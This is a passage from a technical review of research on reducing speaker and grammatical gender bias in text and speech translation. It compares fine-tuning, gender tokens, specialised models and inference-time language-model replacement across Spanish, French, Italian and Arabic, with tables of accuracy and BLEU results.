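Most of these gains were measured on WinoMT or templates, and they shrink on more natural text. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned SMaLL-100 on Saunders and Byrne's 388 German sentences for comparison. WinoMT accuracy rose by 20.6 points, to 78.0%, and spBLEU fell by only 0.2 because training stopped after 200 short steps. They then tested on MT-GenEval, which pairs realistic sentences that differ only in gender. Their stricter scoring required a translation to contain words specific to the right gender and none specific to the wrong one. By this measure, fine-tuning on the hand-written sentences raised German accuracy only from 54.7% to 58.7%. Contrastive learning reached 67.7%, also a much smaller gain than its 27 points on WinoMT.

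Corral and Saralegi found an even wider gap between results on templates and on real text. Fine-tuning on their templates without tags raised accuracy for women from 14% to 96% on held-out templates, but only from 65.8% to 67.1% on Wikipedia sentences. Many of the remaining errors involved foreign names whose gender the model could not identify. Adding tags, which supply information at translation time, fixed many of these errors and raised accuracy on the Wikipedia sentences to 84.8%, a larger gain than fine-tuning alone had produced.

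*Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) applies the mixture of corrected and ordinary data to speech, again to protect BLEU. *Translate With Care* (2025) tested GPT-4, Google Translate and several open models on neutral pronouns, which they almost never translated correctly. To correct this, it fine-tuned mBART-50, the strongest of the models in preliminary tests, on examples in Turkish, Persian and Indonesian.

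Most current language models also go through a kind of fine-tuning called instruction tuning, which trains them further on requests and good responses. Manna and colleagues found in 2026 that this kind of training made models better at using a sentence's context and less likely to assume that people are men.

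## Fine-tuning speech translation on recordings labelled by speaker gender

Most of the fine-tuning described so far teaches a model to use clues in the source sentence. That doesn't help with words whose gender depends on the speaker, such as the translation of "born" in "I was born". The model has to get that information from the voice or from someone who knows the speaker.

In 2020, Gaido and colleagues fine-tuned speech translation models on recordings labelled with the speaker's gender, and supplied the same kind of label at translation time. In Italian, accuracy on feminine words rose from 33.62% to 79.84%, with no loss of BLEU.

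### Labelling speakers by their pronouns

The recordings came from MuST-C, the corpus of translated TED talks that MuST-SHE is also drawn from. Gaido and colleagues noted by hand whether each speaker's TED profile used "he" or "she". This was slow, but each label covers a whole talk, which averages about 109 English–Italian segments. Men gave 68% of the 2,294 talks and spoke 71% of the English–Italian segments (178,841, compared with 71,877 for women).

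A program that guesses gender from pitch would have been much faster, but it would have mislabelled some speakers. Gaido and colleagues also objected in principle to inferring gender from a physical trait, which gives the wrong result for many transgender people. The pronouns in a speaker's profile show which forms they accept in English, which is close to what a translator needs to know.

The labels cover only "he" and "she". Gaido and colleagues left out the few speakers who use "they" because the human translations have no consistent gender-neutral wording for a model to learn from.

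### One model with a token, or two models

The base model is a direct speech translation system, which turns English audio into Italian or French text without first transcribing the English. Gaido and colleagues built two kinds of gender-aware system from this model.

The first kind is a single model with a gender token. Male and female speakers each have their own token, a list of numbers that starts out random and is adjusted during fine-tuning. The researchers tried three places for the token. It can replace the marker that the decoder normally receives before the first word of the translation, be added to the numbers for every target word that the decoder receives, or be added to the audio features at the encoder's input.

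The second kind is a pair of specialised models. Gaido and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of the base model on the men's recordings and another on the women's. Neither copy has a token, so the user or the surrounding software selects the copy that matches the speaker's gender.

Both designs need the same labels. The token model learns from all speakers, so vocabulary that occurs only in men's talks can still help it translate a woman, whereas the feminine specialised model is fine-tuned only on women's segments. The two specialised models also take twice the storage, and a developer has to make every update twice. Neither design has a setting for a speaker whose gender is unknown, so a service that handles such speakers would have to keep the base model too.

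Gaido and colleagues ran each experiment once with all the labelled recordings, which included more segments from men than from women, and once with equal numbers from each. The results were similar. When they trained the token model on all the data, they repeated women's segments to balance each batch.

### Results in Italian and French

The table gives BLEU on all of MuST-SHE, but coverage and accuracy only on its speaker-dependent words. The token model shown is the one with the token at the start of the decoder's input. Both gender-aware systems used all the data.

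| Language | System | BLEU | Feminine coverage | Feminine accuracy | Masculine accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | Text translation model | 33.59 | 66.25 | 16.23 | 88.49 |
| Italian | Speech model after distillation | 23.58 | 58.75 | 20.85 | 84.93 |
| Italian | Base speech model | 27.51 | 58.75 | 33.62 | 80.45 |
| Italian | Gender token | 26.17 | 58.00 | 69.83 | 63.72 |
| Italian | Two specialised models | 27.79 | 62.00 | 79.84 | 95.05 |
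| French | Text translation model | 39.61 | 63.76 | 16.24 | 89.58 |
| French | Speech model after distillation | 31.97 | 58.59 | 26.91 | 79.44 |
| French | Base speech model | 34.25 | 60.47 | 32.30 | 79.55 |
| French | Gender token | 34.13 | 61.88 | 65.78 | 75.00 |
| French | Two specialised models | 34.61 | 62.59 | 79.32 | 93.80 |

Multiplying coverage by accuracy gives the share of feminine words each system produced correctly. In Italian, this was about 20% for the base model, 40% for the token model and nearly 50% for the specialised models. The French figures are almost the same. Coverage did not fall, so the gain in accuracy did not come from avoiding difficult words.

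The token model translated feminine forms more accurately than the base model but masculine forms less accurately. In Italian, its masculine accuracy was 17 points lower, while the specialised models improved on both genders. Gaido and colleagues suggest that the token's random starting values disrupted the base model's tendency to use masculine forms, and that balanced training then brought accuracy for both genders to a similar, middling level.

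The position of the token greatly affected the results. Adding it to every target word reduced BLEU from 27.51 to 22.12 in Italian and from 34.25 to 27.74 in French. Adding it to the audio did not significantly reduce BLEU, but overall gender accuracy in Italian was only 60.39%, compared with 66.81% when the token was at the start.

The rows for the text translation model and the distilled speech model show where some of the bias came from. Translated speech is scarce, so Gaido and colleagues first trained their speech model by knowledge distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a "teacher" model gives to each next word. Their teacher was a text translation model with far more data. It had no access to the speaker's voice and usually chose masculine forms, and the student learned to do the same even when the speaker was a woman. Further training on the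 talks without the teacher raised feminine accuracy in Italian from 20.85% to 33.62%. Even so, the base model was more biased than an earlier direct system by Bentivogli and colleagues whose translations were much worse overall.

Gaido and colleagues also read 100 translated segments from each system. Nouns and the adjectives attached to them always agreed in gender, even when the gender was wrong. For a woman who called herself "the classic Asian student", both gender-aware Italian systems produced "la classica studentessa asiatica", while the base model produced the fully masculine "il classico studente asiatico". Words that didn't have to agree grammatically could still differ in gender, even though the whole sentence had one gender label. For a woman who said "As a researcher, a professor", both gender-aware French systems produced the feminine "chercheuse" followed by the masculine "professeur".

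### When the label contradicts the voice

A gender label is most useful when the speaker's voice would lead the system to use the wrong gendered forms. TED talks contain very few such speakers, so Gaido and colleagues simulated them by giving each recording the opposite gender label and counting gendered forms as correct when they matched that label.

When a woman's voice was labelled masculine, the specialised Italian model produced masculine forms in 94.24% of measurable cases, and the token model did so in 38.17%. When a man's voice was labelled feminine, the figures were 64.57% and 45.78%. In French, they were 94.25% and 55.77% for women's voices, and 59.69% and 45.14% for men's.

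The difference probably comes from the fine-tuning data. In the labelled recordings, the token always matches the gendered forms the speaker uses and nearly always matches the voice, so a model can choose the right forms from either the token or the voice. The base model already relied on the voice to some extent, and nothing in the data discouraged the token model from doing the same. The feminine specialised model was fine-tuned only on recordings of women, so it could fit them by making speaker-dependent words feminine regardless of the voice.

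Gaido and colleagues conclude that the specialised models rely only on the gender information they receive. This describes the masculine model well, but the feminine model less well. In Italian, the feminine model was about 15 points less accurate on men's voices than on women's, so the voice or the base model's masculine default must still have influenced its output.

Later English–Italian experiments traced the token model's weakness to fine-tuning it from an existing system that already relied on the speaker's voice. In *How To Build Competitive Multi-gender Speech Translation Models*, Gaido, Fucci and colleagues (2023) trained a token model from scratch. It reached 27.2 BLEU, 84.0% feminine accuracy and 92.7% masculine accuracy, compared with 26.0 BLEU, 66.8% and 78.0% for a fine-tuned token model. With opposed labels, the model trained from scratch produced the requested masculine form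 in 93.4% of cases and the requested feminine form in 69.0%, somewhat better than a new pair of specialised models.

They also tried two ways of fixing the fine-tuned model. The first trained the encoder to hide the speaker's gender, much as Fleisig and Fellbaum's adversary does for text. It lowered feminine accuracy to 60.7% and raised masculine accuracy to 85.9%. Without gender cues from the voice, the model apparently defaulted to masculine forms instead of using the token. The second altered the pitch and resonance of about 80% of the training recordings to resemble the other gender, so that the voice usually contradicted the token. This raised feminine accuracy by only 2.5 points.

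Training from scratch avoids storing two models, but it requires a gender label for every training recording. Labelling is possible for a corpus made only of TED talks but much harder for a commercial system trained on data from many sources.

### Cheaper labels

When a speaker's gender isn't labelled, a program can sometimes infer it from a human translation. For example, the adjective in an Arabic translation of "I am certain" is masculine or feminine depending on the speaker's gender. Elaraby, Tawfik and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Aware Spoken Language Translation Applied to English-Arabic*, used this to label film subtitles for a text translation model intended for spoken conversation.

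Arabic also marks the gender of the person addressed. In a random sample of 1,000 subtitles, 48.4% depended on the listener's gender and only 4.6% on the speaker's, so labelling only the speaker's gender would miss most gender-dependent sentences in Arabic conversation.

Elaraby and colleagues wrote roughly a dozen grammatical rules to label the gender of speakers and listeners. For example, an adjective that follows the Arabic for "I" has the speaker's gender. Some verb forms can mean "I became", "you became" or "she became", so the program checked the English for "I" or "you". On a sample, 92% to 100% of the labels were correct, depending on the category. The rules found only about half of the cases that revealed a speaker's gender and 70% of those that revealed a listener's, but they still produced 900,000 labelled pairs from 4 million.

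After fine-tuning on these pairs, BLEU rose from 20.04 to 22.18 on 300 test sentences affected by gender. Elaraby and colleagues did not measure gender accuracy, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from better gender choices. Overall BLEU fell by 0.38 when they fine-tuned at the original learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, but rose at a tenth of that rate. To protect other sentences, they used the fine-tuned model only when a second set of rules, applied to the English, predicted that gender would matter.

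The rules are free to run, but they work only for Arabic and need translations that already have the right gender. Microsoft's large speech translation system met neither condition. Its training set contained about 75,000 hours of English speech, or 90 million utterances, and the Spanish and Italian translations came from Microsoft's own translation service. The speech model learned the service's masculine default. Of the words that should have been feminine because the speaker was a woman, it got 10.12% right in Spanish and 8.81% in Italian. Two other large systems, Meta's SeamlessM4T and Nvidia's Canary, had similar scores.

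In *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems*, the Microsoft researchers had a language model correct a small part of this data:

1. They kept utterances whose English transcript contains a first-person pronoun such as "I" or "my", which left 19.4% of the data.
2. They discarded utterances without a speaker-gender label. Most of the corpus already had one.
3. They sampled 2 million of the rest, half from men and half from women.
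4. GPT-4 rewrote each translation in a masculine and a feminine version, changing only words that refer to the speaker.
5. They fine-tuned the speech model on the version that matched each speaker, with ordinary utterances making up 20% of the mixture.

GPT-4 used the correct gender forms for the speaker in 94% of Spanish cases and 93% of Italian cases when its prompt included ten examples that explained the reasoning. Without the reasoning, it sometimes changed the gender of words referring to other people in the sentence.

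The researchers also added a second task to the training. At each moment of the recording, the encoder's output had to allow a small classifier to predict the speaker's gender. The combined loss was

L = α × L_gender + (1 − α) × L_translation

with α set to 0.1. This pushes the encoder to preserve gender information from the voice, the opposite of the adversarial methods. It helped most when the mixture contained many ordinary utterances. With less than 20% of those, BLEU began to fall, and with more, feminine accuracy did.

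Feminine accuracy rose to 87.05% in Spanish and 84.72% in Italian, while masculine accuracy fell by less than two points in both. BLEU on the women's segments rose from 32.6 to 36.5 in Spanish and from 24.67 to 27.2 in Italian, probably largely because there were so many wrong endings to correct. On the men's segments, it fell by 0.7 in Spanish and 0.1 in Italian. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* reports coverage above 80% for all its models. If that also holds for feminine words alone, the fine-tuned models produced more than two-thirds of those words correctly, compared with half for the specialised models of 2020.

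This version needs no label at translation time, but it infers gender from the voice and so fails the speakers whom the pronoun labels were meant to protect. The researchers therefore trained another version with a token for one of three modes: masculine, feminine or automatic. Its training data included men's recordings with feminine translations and women's with masculine ones, so the token often didn't match the voice. Across all speakers, the masculine mode was 90.2% accurate in Spanish and 88.2% in Italian, and the feminine mode 89.1% and 87.5%. The researchers do not report accuracy separately for speakers whose voice doesn't match the token. But if they make up half the test, an average of 87.5% implies at least 75% accuracy on them. A fine-tuned model can evidently follow the token over the voice if its training data includes such mismatches. However, this training made the automatic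 mode less accurate, lowering feminine accuracy by about 6 points in Spanish and 4 in Italian.

The language model took over correcting the translations, but it did not provide the speaker labels. In principle, the masculine and feminine modes could be trained without these labels, since every recording is paired with both translations. Only the automatic mode has to learn which voices go with which forms.

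Labels are also still needed for testing. Züfle, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Need Speech to Evaluate Speech Translation*, tested automatic quality metrics on 1,612 pairs of translations from MuST-SHE, one with the correct gender for the speaker and one without. COMETKiwi, which uses only text, scored the correct version higher in 55% to 62% of cases, depending on the language. BLASER, which also uses the recording, did so in about 52%, barely better than chance. New metrics that the researchers trained on speech did no better than COMETKiwi.

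### Newer systems that lose the speaker's voice

Evidence from 2025 suggests that better speech models do not use the voice well enough to make gender labels unnecessary. In *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently*, Fucci, Gaido and colleagues (2025) compared a conventional encoder-decoder from 2020 with two newer systems, SeamlessM4T and ZeroSwot. The newer systems attach a speech encoder to a text translation model through an adapter, which compresses the audio information and converts it into the text model's input format.

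Fucci and colleagues tested whether information about the speaker's gender remains after this process by training probes, small classifiers that predict gender from the numbers reaching the rest of the model. Random guessing would score around 50. The table shows averages over Spanish, French and Italian. COMET is a learned measure of translation quality.

| System | Probe score (F1) | Feminine accuracy | Masculine accuracy | COMET |
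|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 94.6 | 78.5 | 92.3 | 74.8 |
| ZeroSwot | 61.4 | 50.7 | 74.9 | 83.9 |
| SeamlessM4T | 54.0 | 14.3 | 90.3 | 80.4 |

In ZeroSwot, the probe scored 89.6 before the adapter and 61.4 after it, so the speech encoder had captured the speaker's gender and the adapter removed most of that information. This is as expected, because the adapter has to imitate the representation of written text, which doesn't contain the speaker's voice. Across the three systems and three languages, probe scores and gender accuracy were almost perfectly correlated.

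The comparison involves only three systems, and they differ in more than architecture. The encoder-decoder was trained on TED talks, the same kind of material as the test. Its lead over ZeroSwot also narrows when coverage is taken into account, because ZeroSwot produced more of the annotated words. By that measure, ZeroSwot translated about 35 feminine words in 100 correctly, compared with 46 for the encoder-decoder and 9 for SeamlessM4T.

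Training can help a model preserve more information about how the speaker sounds. *Contrastive Learning for Task-Independent SpeechLLM-Pretraining* (2024) connects a speech encoder to a large language model and trains the system to represent matching speech and text similarly. Its best version was 6.2 points more accurate on gender in MuST-SHE than a system that transcribes the speech before translating it and therefore loses the speaker's voice.

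A model with access to the speaker's voice won't necessarily use it. Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Voice or Stereotype?*, tested five models that take in and produce speech, including GPT-4o-audio and Gemini 2.5. Synthetic male and female voices read passages about stereotypically masculine or feminine topics, and the models had to name the speaker's gender. The topic influenced the answers of all five. When topic and voice conflicted, the worst model was wrong in 90% of cases, compared with 2% when they agreed. Choosing an Italian ending is a different task, and there are newer models now, but the result is a reason not to rely on the voice even for speakers whose voice is typical of their gender.

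The older encoder-decoder appears to do so well because it gets the speaker's gender from the sound of the word "I", much as a text model gets gender from the word "she". In *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025) masked small parts of the recordings to see which ones changed the gender of a translated word, and the most important part was often "I". The information about gender was spread over many frequencies and was strongest in the resonances of the vocal tract, not in the pitch, so changing the pitch alone would probably not make a voice gender-neutral.

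Conti and colleagues also removed the audio information and measured the probabilities the decoder assigned without it. For the words in the test, the masculine form made up 68% to 71% of occurrences in the training data, depending on the language, but the decoder gave it an average probability of 74% to 81%. When the complete model produced a feminine form, the decoder without audio usually gave the masculine form a higher probability.

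## Replacing the decoder's language model at inference: the direct comparison

If a decoder favors masculine forms even without audio, a developer can try to counter that tendency during translation instead of retraining the translation model. Fucci, Gaido and colleagues did this in *Integrating Language Models into Direct Speech Translation* (2023) for English talks translated into Spanish, French and Italian. Their system partly removes the influence of the decoder's internal language model and adds that of a small external one, trained on masculine or feminine first-person sentences depending on the speaker's gender.

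For comparison, the researchers also fine-tuned the same base model into two specialised models, one for women and one for men, following the 2020 method. The specialised models and the inference-time method each got roughly three-quarters of the measurable feminine words right, compared with about half for the base model. The specialised models were better on masculine words in French and Italian, and the inference-time method slowed translation by about 40%.

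### Internal and external language models

A translation decoder predicts each token partly from the tokens before it, as a language model does. In training, it therefore learns patterns in the target language that don't depend on any particular recording, such as that "Soy" ("I am") often comes before an adjective in Spanish. These patterns make up the decoder's internal language model. Men speak most of the TED segments in the training data, so Fucci and colleagues assumed that the internal model favours masculine forms.

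An external language model is a separate network trained only on target-language text. Researchers in speech recognition already used such models during decoding to help with rare words and unfamiliar subjects. Fucci and colleagues trained two for each target language, one masculine and one feminine. Their system selects the one that matches the speaker and looks for the translation y of a recording x with the highest score:

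score(y) = log p_base(y | x) − β₁ × log p_internal(y) + β₂ × log p_external(y)

Here p_base is the ordinary probability from the translation model. The weights β₁ and β₂ set how much of the internal model to remove and how much of the external model to add. A translation's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the system can apply the rule at every step of beam search.

Bayes' rule explains the subtraction. The probability of a translation y given a recording x is proportional to p(x | y) × p(y), where p(x | y) is how well the recording fits the translation and p(y) is how likely the translation is without the recording. Dividing by the internal model's probability removes p(y), and multiplying by the external model's probability replaces it. In logarithms, the division becomes a subtraction and the multiplication becomes an addition. With both weights at 1, the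 replacement would be complete. Fucci and colleagues kept it partial because the external model has no access to the recording and, with too much weight, could override what the speaker said.

The internal model has no weights of its own that a program could read out. To estimate it, Fucci and colleagues gave the decoder an input that says nothing about any particular recording. This was the average of the encoder's output over all the training recordings:

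c = (1 / Σₙ Tₙ) × Σₙ Σₜ hₙ,ₜ

Here, hₙ,ₜ is the encoder's output at time step t of recording n, and Tₙ is the number of time steps in that recording. p_internal is the decoder's prediction when c replaces the real encoder output. The method requires a pass through the training audio, but no labels or further training.

### First-person sentences from web text

The external models learn from sentences whose grammar reveals the speaker's gender, such as "Soy nueva en esta zona" ("I am new to this area"), which has a feminine adjective. Fucci and colleagues extracted these from ParaCrawl, a large collection of web text, using regular expressions (text search patterns) that match constructions referring to "I" and containing a gendered word. Elaraby and colleagues used similar rules for Arabic subtitles but required sentence pairs, whereas an external language model needs only text in the target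 language, which is much easier to find.

*GenderCrawl*, a text collection from the Fondazione Bruno Kessler, a research institute in Trento, is free to use and adapt. The feminine training text contains 2.4 million words in Spanish, 5.5 million in French and 4.2 million in Italian. The masculine text is larger in every language, at 4.1, 13.7 and 8.9 million words respectively. This imbalance matters less than it would in ordinary training data because each external model is trained on text for only one gender, though the feminine model has less text to learn vocabulary from.

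Each external model has 23 million weights, compared with 116 million for the speech translation model. Both must use the same token vocabulary, since the scoring rule adds up the models' scores for each token. This vocabulary put feminine forms at a small disadvantage. Fucci and colleagues had derived it from the TED translations, where feminine words are rarer, and the procedure splits rare words into more pieces. The Spanish for a male teacher, "maestro", is a single token, while the feminine "maestra" is split into "maes" and "tra". Fucci and colleagues suggest that external models working with single characters might handle feminine endings better.

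### One decoding step

Suppose a woman says "I am new here" and the system has produced "Soy". The numbers in this example are invented. The base model gives "nuevo" a probability of 0.60 and "nueva" 0.30. The internal model gives them 0.70 and 0.20, and the feminine external model gives them 0.05 and 0.80. With β₁ = 0.2, β₂ = 0.3 and natural logarithms, the scores are:

nuevo: log 0.60 − 0.2 × log 0.70 + 0.3 × log 0.05 = −0.51 + 0.07 − 0.90 = −1.34

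nueva: log 0.30 − 0.2 × log 0.20 + 0.3 × log 0.80 = −1.20 + 0.32 − 0.07 = −0.95

The feminine form has the higher score, so the system now ranks "nueva" first, although the base model considered "nuevo" twice as likely.

Most of this change comes from the external model. Subtracting the internal model alone would only reduce the lead of "nuevo" from 2:1 to about 1.6:1. Adding the external model alone would put "nueva" slightly ahead, at about 1.15:1. With both changes, "nueva" leads by nearly 1.5:1.

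With these weights and these two language models, the correction can switch a word from masculine to feminine only if the base model considers the masculine form no more than about three times as likely. If the base model gave "nuevo" a probability of 0.80 and "nueva" 0.15, the system would still choose "nuevo". This helps explain why the method can get many feminine words wrong even when it has the correct speaker label.

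The same limit keeps the external model from overriding the base model's clear preferences in the rest of the sentence. Suppose that, later in the sentence, the base model gives "zona" ("area") a probability of 0.90 and "casa" ("house") 0.01, while the external model gives them 0.10 and 0.40. If the internal model rates the two words equally, "zona" still scores far higher, because the external model's 4 to 1 preference counts for only about 1.5 to 1 after weighting. The external model mostly affects choices where the base model's alternatives are close in probability, and these include many gendered endings.

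### Setting the two weights

Fucci and colleagues had no separate validation set with the annotations they needed, so they tuned the weights on MuST-SHE, the benchmark they also used for the final results. To avoid testing weights on the sentences used to choose them, they ran ten-fold cross-validation. They divided the benchmark into ten parts, chose the weights on nine, translated the tenth with those weights, and repeated this until they had translated every part.

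They considered every combination of weights from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, which makes 441 pairs, and looked for the highest harmonic mean of gender accuracy and BLEU:

H = 2 × accuracy × BLEU / (accuracy + BLEU)

The procedure favours translation quality, although it was meant to give the two goals equal importance. It uses a harmonic mean, which is more sensitive to the smaller number, and accuracy is around 75 while BLEU is around 35. At those values, losing one BLEU point cancels out a gain of four to five points of accuracy. A developer who cared more about gender could choose higher weights.

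The average weight for the internal model was between 0.20 and 0.29 for women and between 0.13 and 0.20 for men. For the external model, it was between 0.31 and 0.39 for women and between 0.25 and 0.31 for men. In Spanish and French, both weights were clearly higher for women, as one would expect if the base model leans toward masculine forms. In Italian, only the internal weight was higher for women, and the external weights were almost identical for women and men.

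Small changes in the weights made little difference to the results. Accuracy rose steadily with the weight of the external model, while BLEU was best when both weights were fairly low and close to each other. The best weights were similar across the three languages, which suggests that a developer might reuse them for another Romance language, although Fucci and colleagues did not test this.

### Results for the three languages

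The Spanish results give the fullest comparison of the base model, the two specialised models and the inference-time method. All figures except BLEU are for feminine speaker-dependent words. The last column is coverage multiplied by accuracy.

| Spanish system | BLEU | Coverage | Accuracy | Correct feminine forms per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 34.8 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 31 |
| Specialised models | 35.2 | 66.8 | 76.8 | 51 |
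| Inference-time method | 34.4 | 71.2 | 76.7 | 55 |

The two methods have practically the same accuracy, but the inference-time method produces more of the annotated words and so gets about four more in every hundred right. Its coverage, the share of annotated words it produces, is significantly higher than that of both other systems. Fucci and colleagues tested significance at the 95% level by repeatedly resampling the test sentences. The inference-time method's BLEU score is significantly lower than the specialised models', by 0.8 points, but its 0.4-point drop from the base model is within chance variation.

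The method also improved on the base model in French and Italian, for both genders:

| Language | System | Feminine accuracy | Masculine accuracy | Correct feminine forms per 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | Base model | 45.7 | 71.6 | 31 |
| Spanish | Inference-time method | 76.7 | 82.3 | 55 |
| French | Base model | 52.0 | 72.5 | 29 |
| French | Inference-time method | 79.2 | 84.5 | 44 |
| Italian | Base model | 49.5 | 77.3 | 25 |
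| Italian | Inference-time method | 74.9 | 84.9 | 41 |

All six gains in accuracy are significant. The count of 29 for the French base model is based on an assumed coverage of about 55.5%, derived from that model's average of 58.0% across the three languages. French coverage of feminine words therefore hardly changed, while Italian coverage rose from 50.6% to 54.1%, significantly above both the base and the specialised models. BLEU in French was 29.8 with and without the method. In Italian it was 27.2 with the method, not significantly different from either of the other systems.

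The inference-time method did not differ significantly from the specialised models on feminine accuracy in any language. In Italian, it scored 74.9% and they scored 73.3%. Retraining did better on masculine accuracy, significantly so in French and Italian. In a 2023 paper on gender tokens that uses the same training talks and model design, Gaido and colleagues report 92.5% masculine accuracy for a pair of specialised Italian models that also scored 73.3% on feminine words. If these are the same models, as the matching score suggests, the inference-time method was 7.6 points worse on masculine words. Measured by correct forms rather than accuracy, it got about 44 in 100 Italian masculine words right, compared with 40 for the base model and 49 for the specialised models.

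Some of the errors that the method corrected were feminine forms used for a male speaker, the reverse of the usual bias. When a man said "I was hired as a curator", the base model translated "I was hired" into Italian as the feminine "sono stata assunta", followed by the masculine "curatore". The inference-time method produced "sono stato assunto come curatore". The method also corrected masculine forms used for women. For a woman who said "I was tired of faking normal", it changed the French "fatigué" to "fatiguée".

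The experiment did not compare the two methods on quite equal terms. The external models learned from millions of words of additional text, while the specialised models had only the TED talks. Fucci and colleagues attribute the higher feminine coverage to this extra text, so a specialised system that also used it might close the gap. They also tuned the inference-time method's weights on sentences from the test benchmark, though never on the ones being scored. They simply fine-tuned the specialised models for seven passes over the data.

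Fine-tuned specialised models are also no longer the best retraining method. In Italian, the token model that Gaido and colleagues trained from scratch was about 9 points more accurate than the inference-time method on feminine words and 8 points more accurate on masculine ones. The inference-time method is still the easier choice for an existing system, but these results favour the token method for a developer about to train a new model on labelled talks.

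### Leaving the internal model in

Fucci and colleagues also tested the external models without subtracting the internal one. Gender accuracy rose significantly above the base model's in every language, but always less than with the subtraction. Translation quality suffered more clearly. Spanish BLEU fell to 33.7, significantly below the base model's 34.8 and the specialised models' 35.2. French BLEU fell from 29.8 to 29.3. Only Italian showed no such loss.

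The likely reason is that the base model and the external model both score how probable a sentence is in the target language, so the system counts this twice. This favours sentences that are common in web text over accurate translations of what the speaker said. In one Spanish example, the version without subtraction translated "alienated" as "aislada" ("isolated"). In a French one, it turned "faking normal" into "having the impression of being normal". The full method kept the right meaning of "alienated", and in French it repeated the base model's "d'avoir l'air normal" ("of seeming normal").

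Subtracting part of the internal language model also allows a larger weight on the external one. The best external weight was higher with the subtraction for both genders in all three languages. For Spanish women, for example, it rose from 0.31 to 0.39. So the external model contributes most of the improvement in gender, but the subtraction lets it contribute more without lowering BLEU.

### Does the internal model carry the bias?

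Fucci and colleagues assumed that the decoder's internal model was biased, and the success of their method doesn't prove it. Adding a feminine language model could raise feminine accuracy even if the internal model were neutral. A better test comes from the measurements that Conti and colleagues made of the decoder without audio. For each speaker-dependent word, they calculated a masculine preference:

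preference = p(masculine) / (p(masculine) + p(feminine))

A value of 0.5 is neutral. To estimate the internal model, they replaced the encoder's output with zeros rather than with an average over recordings. Earlier work on speech recognition had found that this works about as well as more complicated estimates.

They examined the older Transformer that makes good use of the speaker's voice and a set of newer models with a Conformer encoder, which adds layers suited to short patterns in sound. All were trained only on the TED talks. The Conformers are the more relevant test because Fucci and colleagues' base model has the same kind of encoder and a similar level of bias. Depending on the language, feminine accuracy was 39.2% to 49.8% for the Conformers and 45.7% to 52.0% for the base model. The ranges in the table cover the three target languages.

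| Measure | Transformer | Conformers |
|---|---|---|
| Masculine preference of the internal model | 0.74–0.81 | 0.63–0.64 |
| The same, when the full model chose a masculine form | 0.85–0.88 | 0.71–0.74 |
| The same, when the full model chose a feminine form | 0.58–0.71 | 0.48–0.49 |
| Correlation between the preferences of the internal and the full model | 0.38–0.47 | 0.62–0.65 |

The internal model favours masculine forms in both designs, as assumed, but the strength of this bias varies a lot. In the Transformer, it exceeds the masculine share of these words in the training data, while in the Conformers it falls slightly below that share.

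Yet the Transformer translates women's words far more accurately (77% to 81% feminine accuracy), because the audio often overrides the internal model. For the Italian translation of "become" in one woman's talk, its internal model gave the masculine "diventato" a preference of 0.85, while the full model gave the feminine "diventata" 0.99. The correlations show that the Conformers stay closer to their internal models. Their poor results for women seem to come at least as much from weak use of the voice as from a strong masculine bias in the decoder.

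This fits the small effect of the subtraction. If the internal preference is 0.64, the odds are about 1.8 to 1 in favour of the masculine form. Subtracting the internal model with a weight of 0.2 shifts those odds by only about 12%, while the feminine external model in the invented example shifts them by a factor of 2.3. The method works mainly by supplying the gender that the base model failed to get from the audio, and less by removing a bias.

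Conti and colleagues' masking experiment also suggests that masculine forms are the default. When they hid up to a fifth of a recording, choosing the parts that most influenced a gendered word, the Transformer switched gender for 52% to 67% of feminine words and 19% to 25% of masculine ones. Feminine forms therefore depended more on evidence in the audio than masculine forms did. The difference was smaller in the Conformers, which switched 45% to 51% of feminine words and 34% to 41% of masculine ones.

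These measurements come from different trained models than the one Fucci and colleagues corrected, and cover only 309 to 453 words per language. Nobody has yet measured whether the method helps most on words where the internal preference is strongest, which would test the explanation more directly.

### Words about other people

A feminine language model could also put words about other people in the feminine. If a woman says that her brother is tired, for example, the adjective should stay masculine. Fucci and colleagues therefore tested the method on about 500 MuST-SHE sentences per language in which the gendered words refer to someone other than the speaker.

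The method barely reduced accuracy. On masculine words, accuracy fell by 1.1 points in Spanish and 1.9 in French and rose slightly in Italian, but none of these changes was significant. On feminine words, it rose by 1.3 to 2.7 points, and only the rise in Italian was significant. Fucci and colleagues conclude that the method does not significantly alter the gender given to people other than the speaker.

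The coverage results are slightly less favourable. Coverage fell significantly for feminine words in Italian, from 60.3% to 56.9%, and for masculine words in French, from 66.6% to 63.1%. Multiplying coverage by accuracy gives the number of correct forms per 100, which fell from 39.0 to 38.3 for Italian feminine words, even though accuracy had improved, and from about 56 to 52 for French masculine words. Acceptable synonyms may have replaced some of the missing words, but the drop is a reason to check other people's words separately when a system uses this method.

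### When the label contradicts the voice

Fucci and colleagues also repeated Gaido and colleagues' test with opposed gender labels. The table shows averages over the three languages.

| System | BLEU | Masculine accuracy, women's voices | Feminine accuracy, men's voices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.5 | 50.9 | 26.1 |
| Specialised models | 28.2 | 83.0 | 54.7 |
| Inference-time method | 28.0 | 70.6 | 58.1 |

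The base model takes no gender label, so its accuracy only shows how often it happened to produce the requested gender. The inference-time method raised the share of masculine forms for women's voices by 19.7 points and the share of feminine forms for men's voices by 32.0 points. It was 3.4 points better than the specialised models at producing feminine forms for men's voices, but 12.4 points worse at producing masculine forms for women's voices.

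Accounting for coverage does not change the ranking of the two methods. For women's voices, coverage was 60.3% with the inference-time method and 56.6% with the specialised models. Multiplying average coverage by average accuracy gives roughly 43 correct masculine forms per 100 for the inference-time method and 47 for the specialised models. For men's voices, the corresponding figures for feminine forms are about 33 and 31.

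So a woman whose voice sounds male to listeners would still get the wrong form in about four of ten measurable cases. Her voice still influences the base model's probabilities, and the external model can outweigh that influence only when the difference is moderate. The from-scratch token model did better in its Italian test.

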